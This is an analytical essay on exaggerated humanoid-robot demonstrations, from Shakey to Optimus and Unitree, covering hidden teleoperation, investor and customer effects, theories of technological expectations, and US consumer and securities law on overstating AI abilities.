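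| Case | What people saw or read | Missing information | Who corrected it, and when | What the developer gained | What it suggested about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shakey, 1970 | A magazine story about a robot that reasons its way to a box | Frequent failures, specially prepared rooms | Minsky, almost at once, and SRI staff later | Lasting fame; effect on funding unclear | Human-level machines within 3 to 8 years |
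| Pepper, 2014 | A robot that "reads emotions" and chats like a friend | It sorted moods into a few categories and often misheard people | Owners, over months or years of use | 1,000 robots sold in a minute | Machines understand feelings |
| Jibo, 2014 | A video of a household companion | Some features did not exist yet, as the web page admitted | Reviewers, three years later | $3.66 million from backers | Machines will soon be good company |
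| Sophia, 2017 | A "basically alive" robot on television | Writers had prepared most of its lines | Goertzel and journalists, within seven months | $30,000 to $50,000 per appearance | AGI is already here |
| Optimus, 2024 | Robots chatting and serving drinks | Remote operators, whom Musk did not mention on the webcast | Bloomberg, within days | Unclear; Tesla's shares fell the next day | Robots understand people |
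| Figure at BMW, 2025 | A post about a "fleet" at work | One robot at a time, practising outside production hours | BMW, through Fortune, within months | Unclear; Figure was raising money at the time | Humanoids already do factory jobs in numbers |
| NEO, 2025 | A robot doing housework | No caption on the scenes with an operator | 1X and a reviewer, around the launch | 69 million impressions; orders unknown | Robots can run a home |
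| IRON, 2025 | A robot walking like a model | Whether anyone was steering it | XPeng, which proved that no person was inside | Two rounds of publicity | To doubters, that a real advance was fake |
| Unitree's gala, 2026 | Kung fu and vaulting | The robots' weakness at handling objects | Unitree's own prospectus, within about six months | National fame, at some cost to profit | Robots are close to human ability |

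The quickest corrections came from people who already knew the facts. Bloomberg had sources close to the Tesla event, and BMW knew how many robots were in its own plant. Pepper's owners each had to learn the facts for themselves, and The Wall Street Journal reported their experiences six years after sales began.

### Lies, omissions and optimism

The developers in these cases were at fault in different ways. Sophia's scripted remark that it had searched the web and Hanson's agreement that the robot was "basically alive" were false statements about the present, which someone could have checked that day. Adcock's "fleet" is a borderline case, because he could argue that two robots taking turns count as a fleet.

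Tesla's webcast misled people by omission. The robots and the drinks were real, but viewers needed to know about the operators to interpret what they saw. An omission can mislead as badly as a lie, and it is harder for critics to attack because they have no false statement to quote.

Musk's production forecasts look more like sincere optimism, since Tesla gave up a car production line for the robot. But sincerity is a weaker excuse when the forecaster can easily check the facts, as Musk could in his own factories, and it weakens further with each missed date.

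Sometimes developers don't correct an audience's mistake. Goertzel knew that many people took Sophia for an AGI, and SRI still repeats Life magazine's description of Shakey on its website. A silent developer deserves more blame if it caused the misunderstanding or could easily have cleared it up. Musk, for example, could have cleared up the misunderstanding on the Tesla webcast with one sentence.

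Some advertising is hard to classify. Digital Journal's *Chinese firm sells hyper-real, 'always loyal' humanoid robots* (2026) quotes a promise that such a robot "will love you unconditionally". A buyer could take this as a playful way of saying that the robot won't leave, or as a claim that it has feelings. Customers can't disprove a claim about feelings by using the robot, so the seller risks little by making it.

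### Investors

In early 2025, when Adcock wrote about his "fleet", Figure was seeking a valuation of $39.5 billion. BMW then gave Fortune its much more modest account. That September, investors valued Figure at $39 billion, according to OODA Loop's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower*. The correction doesn't seem to have lowered Figure's valuation much, but the exaggeration may not have raised it either. Large investors can ask for private data, and they may have invested because of Figure's engineers or general enthusiasm for AI.

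Information given to investors privately can mislead them too. Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, is suing the company over his dismissal. According to VnExpress' *Engineer says he was fired*, he alleges that a safety plan that had helped secure the investment was "gutted" in the month the funding round closed.

Share prices are easier to study because they are public, but they don't show that demonstrations reliably benefit developers. Tesla's share price fell after its "We, Robot" event. Unitree's shares closed their first day of trading at 5.6 times the offer price, six months after the gala, although The Star's *China's robots know kung fu and can scale walls* (2026) described humanoids as a technology that "wows but has yet to prove its viability". Fame probably helped, but Unitree's sales were also growing fast, and nobody can separate the two effects using one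 day's trading.

The best evidence that a claim about a robot can move a share price comes from the American company Richtech Robotics. On 27 January 2026 it announced a "joint engineering effort" with Microsoft to improve its ADAM robot, in a press release quoted in Rosen Law Firm's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026). The news outlet Hunterbrook Media published a denial 52 hours later. According to Robbins Geller, a law firm that represents shareholders, the article said that Richtech had merely taken part in a standard customer engagement with "no commercial element". The D&O Diary's *Securities suit alleges AI washing stock price pump* (2026) reports that the shares fell by 20.87% and then by another 10.9%, which left them at

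(1 − 0.2087) × (1 − 0.109) ≈ 0.705

of their earlier price. Part of this 29.5% loss was presumably the value investors had put on the partnership, and part was lost trust in the company's managers. The claim was also about a business partner and not about what the robot could do, so it is only indirect evidence on demonstrations.

### Recruits, customers and governments

Engineers may prefer to join a company they have seen on television. Lemaignan, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Humanoids*, write that talent follows hype, but they give no figures. In October 2026 Boston Dynamics, long famous for its videos, hired Rohit Prasad, a former head of AI at Amazon, as chief executive. Pearl (2026), in *Amid Its Big Humanoid Robot Rollout*, connects the appointment with the company's move into large-scale manufacturing, which may have attracted Prasad more than the videos did. Companies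 could find out whether hype draws applicants by asking them why they applied, but they don't seem to have published any such answers.

The evidence about customers is much better. Jibo's 7,312 backers paid an average of about $501 each based on little more than a video and a web page, so the promotion must have produced most of those orders. Hanson Robotics benefited even more directly, because clients who hired Sophia were paying for attention.

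Business customers are harder to keep. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, says in TechTarget's *Humanoid robots not quite ready for primetime* that companies tend to think of humanoids as "plug-and-play, much like a human employee". They then find they have to recalibrate the robot and reorganise the work around it, often at high cost. Exaggeration might therefore help a developer make a first sale but put the customer off ordering again.

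State support for humanoids is substantial. Lemaignan and colleagues report that in 2025 South Korea announced an investment of 1 trillion won (about $710 million) in them. China's industry ministry set its targets for humanoids in 2023, so the dance by Unitree's robots at the 2025 gala can't have started the policy. Public shows may have made the policy more popular and easier to continue, even after the planning agency warned of a bubble.

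### Pressure from rivals' videos

A company may also exaggerate because its competitors do. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, discuss the idea that intense competition pushes companies to make claims about an increasingly distant future. This is plausible for humanoids. Once one developer has shown a robot doing kung fu, a rival's robot that slowly picks up a cup looks less advanced, even if picking up the cup is harder. Lemaignan and colleagues note that typical demonstrations now feature boxing, martial arts or warehouse work.

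That similarity could also arise simply because all the developers found the same things easy to teach. Without emails or testimony from inside a company, outsiders can't tell whether it exaggerated because of a rival's video.

Rivals also have a reason to expose each other. When Musk publicly asked about Figure's living-room video, for example, Adcock clearly denied that the robot was teleoperated. A competitor's engineers are well placed to recognise signs of teleoperation that most viewers would miss.

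### When honesty loses money, and when it pays

A simple example shows why a company that admits its robot's limits can lose out. Suppose that half of all robot makers have a machine that works by itself, which makes the company worth $100 million. The other half need an operator and are worth $20 million. All of them release the same kind of unlabelled video, and investors can't tell them apart. A sensible investor would value each company at

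0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = $60 million.

A maker's valuation would fall from $60 million to $20 million if it added "a person is steering" to its video, so it has a strong reason to leave that out. Companies with the better robots also lose, because investors undervalue them by $40 million. Labeling their videos "autonomous" won't help if the other companies can use the same label.

It does help to have a test that the weaker robots would fail, such as a long live broadcast or a set of tasks chosen by an outsider. If all the better companies take the test, investors can conclude that the rest need operators and value them at $20 million. Those companies then lose nothing by admitting that they do. This only works if investors notice which companies haven't taken the test, and if the better companies think it is worth the effort. A company with a good robot might stay away for the reason Adcock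 gives, that live events waste his engineers' time.

Repeated dealings also make honesty pay. Suppose a robot maker could earn $2 million by exaggerating its way into a factory trial. If there is a 90% chance that the trial exposes the exaggeration, and the maker would then lose a later order worth $10 million in profit, the expected loss is

0.9 × 10 = $9 million,

which is far more than the gain. Television viewers place no later order, so deceiving them carries no such penalty.

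Expertise alone does not protect an audience from exaggeration. The professional investors and analysts who misjudged Optimus in 2024 knew a lot about Tesla but could see the operators no better than other guests could. BMW could count the robots and watch them work before it brought in Figure's next model, but no one else benefited from what it knew until a journalist asked. Adcock's post was on LinkedIn, where most readers would never deal with Figure.

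### Promises that help to make themselves true

Developers could reply that new technologies need bold promises. Such promises are studied in the sociology of expectations, a field that Borup, Brown and colleagues presented in a 2006 journal editorial, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*. The field's central idea is that promises help cause what happens as well as forecast it. Brown and Michael suggest looking "at" the future instead of "into" it, meaning studying how people use it today to "marshal resources, coordinate activities and manage uncertainty".

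The sociologist Harro van Lente argues that a technological promise can "mobilise attention, guide efforts and legitimate actions". He adds in *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations* that official forecasting exercises are only a small part of this, because informal expectations circulate wherever people develop technology.

For example, a supplier might build a factory for cheap robot hands only if it expected orders for 100,000 of them, but robot makers could sell enough robots to place those orders only if hands were cheap. If a confident forecast persuades both that the market will exist, the supplier builds the factory, prices fall and the market appears. This may partly explain why Unitree's humanoids have become much cheaper, though better motors and the company's experience with robot dogs could also explain it.

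This is a good argument for ambitious promises, but a much weaker one for misleading demonstrations. The supplier has to believe that a market is coming, but not that today's robots work without operators. *Social Dynamics of Expectations and Expertise*, an article on AI in humanitarian work, argues, however, that blurring what AI does now with what it might do later encourages people to take part. If so, a developer who carefully separates the two might attract less help. Unitree's experience suggests that the effect isn't decisive, because investors rushed to buy its shares even though the company admitted in its prospectus that humanoids were poor at handling objects.

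Promises also can't overcome every obstacle. As Brown and Michael put it, "the past is littered with failed futures". A forecast can bring Tesla more money and suppliers, but it can't make a robot hand's fingers last longer.

### Disappointment, misdirected money and lost trust

Brown and Michael studied the use of animal organs in human transplants, a field that had swung between great hopes and disappointment. They write that failed expectations in biotechnology have sometimes severely damaged the reputation of whole professions and industries. They also discuss how people far from the research tend to underplay its uncertainties. The robot cases fit this pattern well, since SRI's reports and Unitree's risk section were full of doubts that readers of *Life* and viewers of the gala never saw.

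It is less clear that disappointment has damaged robotics as a whole. Pepper and Jibo failed commercially, yet investors were enthusiastic about Figure a few years later. Individual customers and backers lost money, but investors as a group either forgot the failures quickly or thought that new AI had made success more likely.

Misdirected money is harder still to measure, because nobody knows what investors would have funded instead. Bill Ray, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told TechTarget that buyers should look for robots that can do several jobs, whatever their shape. For a single job, a specialised arm is often quicker to install than a humanoid. A warehouse that chooses the humanoid because of hype wastes money, but there seems to be no good estimate of how often this happens.

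The suspicion XPeng faced is the best example of lost trust, because the company was honest and still had to cut open its robot to convince people that it was a machine.

### The responsible-robotics critique

Lemaignan and colleagues are part of a movement for responsible robotics, which asks everyone who designs, sells, uses or maintains robots to act responsibly towards the people affected. Besides objecting to individual exaggerations, they argue that young companies need an exciting story to attract investment and often to survive. Journalists repeat the story, public expectations rise, and the companies then have to meet or exceed them.

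They worry most that a humanlike robot will win people's trust before it has proved reliable. People respond to eye contact and a friendly voice as they would with another person, even though the machine may understand very little. They warn that the result could be "trust-inducing rather than trustworthy machines". They want developers to make a robot's limits and uncertainty obvious in its behavior, so that people trust it only as far as its performance justifies.

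They also criticise their own profession, writing that academic researchers stage careful demonstrations to win grants and attention, which contributes to the belief that general-purpose humanoids are imminent. They add that the robots' hardware is maturing faster than the software, and that developers reuse the same code in factories and care homes without systematically checking that it suits both.

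Their boldest claim is that the field has settled on the human shape without properly debating it, perhaps more from habit than need. This seems too strong. Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humanoid Factors* that a humanoid can learn from the huge number of recordings of people doing things, which are of little use to most other robots. Figure's results partly support this, because its robots did far worse in unfamiliar homes when trained without such recordings. But Figure didn't compare different body shapes, so a wheeled robot with two good hands might have benefited just as much.

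Lemaignan and colleagues present an argument without new data, and they readily accept that robots' walking and balance have improved remarkably. Their case is strongest on trust and weakest on how much harm the hype has done.

### Developers who warn against hype

Several of the best-informed warnings come from people with something to sell. Lemaignan works for PAL Robotics, a Spanish robot maker. Jonathan Hurst, who thinks useful home robots are ten years away, co-founded Agility Robotics, which sells humanoids for warehouses. Investors who believe him have more reason to back his company than one making home robots. LeCun's company is developing the kind of AI that he says today's humanoids lack. Musk criticised scripted demonstrations while promising a better one from Tesla.

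The warnings may still be right, but a warning about competitors does the speaker no harm, so it deserves less weight than an admission about the speaker's own product. Steve Chambers made such an admission when he wrote to Jibo's backers about crashes and slow replies. Unitree's risk section was another, although the company was legally required to disclose risks.

### What US law forbids

Two sets of American rules are relevant, one protecting customers and the other investors. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on deceptive business practices. DiResta (2026) explains in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* that under President Trump the agency has become less willing to restrict an AI tool just because people might misuse it. In December 2025 it set aside an order against Rytr, whose writing software could produce fake reviews. The FTC still pursues companies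 that make false claims about their AI.

One of those companies was Workado, which sold software for detecting AI-written text. The FTC alleged that Workado advertised it for general use although the developers had trained it mainly on academic writing. A robot maker would make a similar claim if it trained a robot in one kitchen and advertised it for any home. The law firm Benesch describes another case, in which a company sold "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing it against human lawyers.

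The FTC's power to recover money is limited. The FTC's *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) explains that, under a Supreme Court ruling, the agency can't go straight to federal court to obtain refunds for ordinary deception. It must first win a final order in its own proceedings and then sue for the money, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). A company that expects to pay little, and only after a long delay, has less reason to be careful about its claims.

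Investors have stronger protection. The closest parallel to a hidden robot operator is Nate, a shopping app that supposedly used AI to complete purchases. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that hundreds of workers in the Philippines secretly made the purchases by hand, and that the true automation rate was "effectively zero percent". The SEC (2025), which regulates American securities markets, alleges that the founder, Albert Saniger, told one investor that the rate was above 90%. He raised more than $40 million. These are allegations, and he is presumed innocent. Here too, a news exposé preceded the charges, as well as the company's collapse, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025).

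Shareholders can also sue. *AI-related securities litigation* (2026), a study by the economics consultancy CRA, counted 87 AI-related class actions in the United States between 2021 and March 2026, of which 37 alleged "AI washing", or overstating a company's AI abilities. The study counted complaints regardless of their outcome, so its figures don't measure how often the investors were right.

No American enforcement case or shareholder suit seems to have been about a humanoid demonstration. The Richtech suit comes close because it involves a robot, but it is about a press release. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) shows that Gruendel's suit against Figure concerns safety and his dismissal.

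A suit over "We, Robot" would have been difficult to win. Nobody could buy an Optimus, Tesla's shares fell before the news about the operators came out, and a robot at the bar had told a guest that a human was assisting it. American law also protects many forecasts by listed companies that come with proper warnings. A suit over NEO might be no easier, because although 1X took deposits, it told customers about its operators first. Nate's case is different because Saniger allegedly gave investors a specific false number, which prosecutors can compare with the company's records.

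### Do explanations and labels work?

Lemaignan and colleagues argue that being open about a robot's limits isn't enough unless its users also receive training. Training is reasonable for a nurse who will work beside a robot every day, but it can't help the millions who will only see a video. There is little direct evidence on whether disclosure works. Two of the experiments on robots suggest that descriptions and spoken warnings can help, but Goertzel thought that audiences ignored his explanations of Sophia. Nobody seems to have tested a caption disclosing teleoperation.

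The timing of an explanation probably matters as much as its content. Suppose that only 5% of the video's viewers read a later news article, and that it corrects the mistake for all of them. A caption that every viewer sees would correct as many people if it worked on one viewer in 20, and four times as many if it worked on one in five. These numbers are invented, but they show why a modestly effective caption could be better than an excellent article.

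Video captions don't reach people who see a robot in person. Digital Journal's *Humanoid AI robot seeks to win over skeptical New Yorkers* (2026) reports that a humanoid walked down Fifth Avenue in New York on 3 December 2026. Passers-by at an event like this would need a sign or a member of staff to tell them whether anyone was steering the robot.

The FTC has proposed a useful standard for AI companies whose systems pursue aims users wouldn't expect. DiResta explains that a disclosure must be clear, conspicuous and sufficient to change what consumers expect, so small print doesn't count. The proposal covers the answers AI systems give, not robot videos, but a robot maker could apply the same standard before publishing a video, simply by asking test viewers who they think is controlling the robot.
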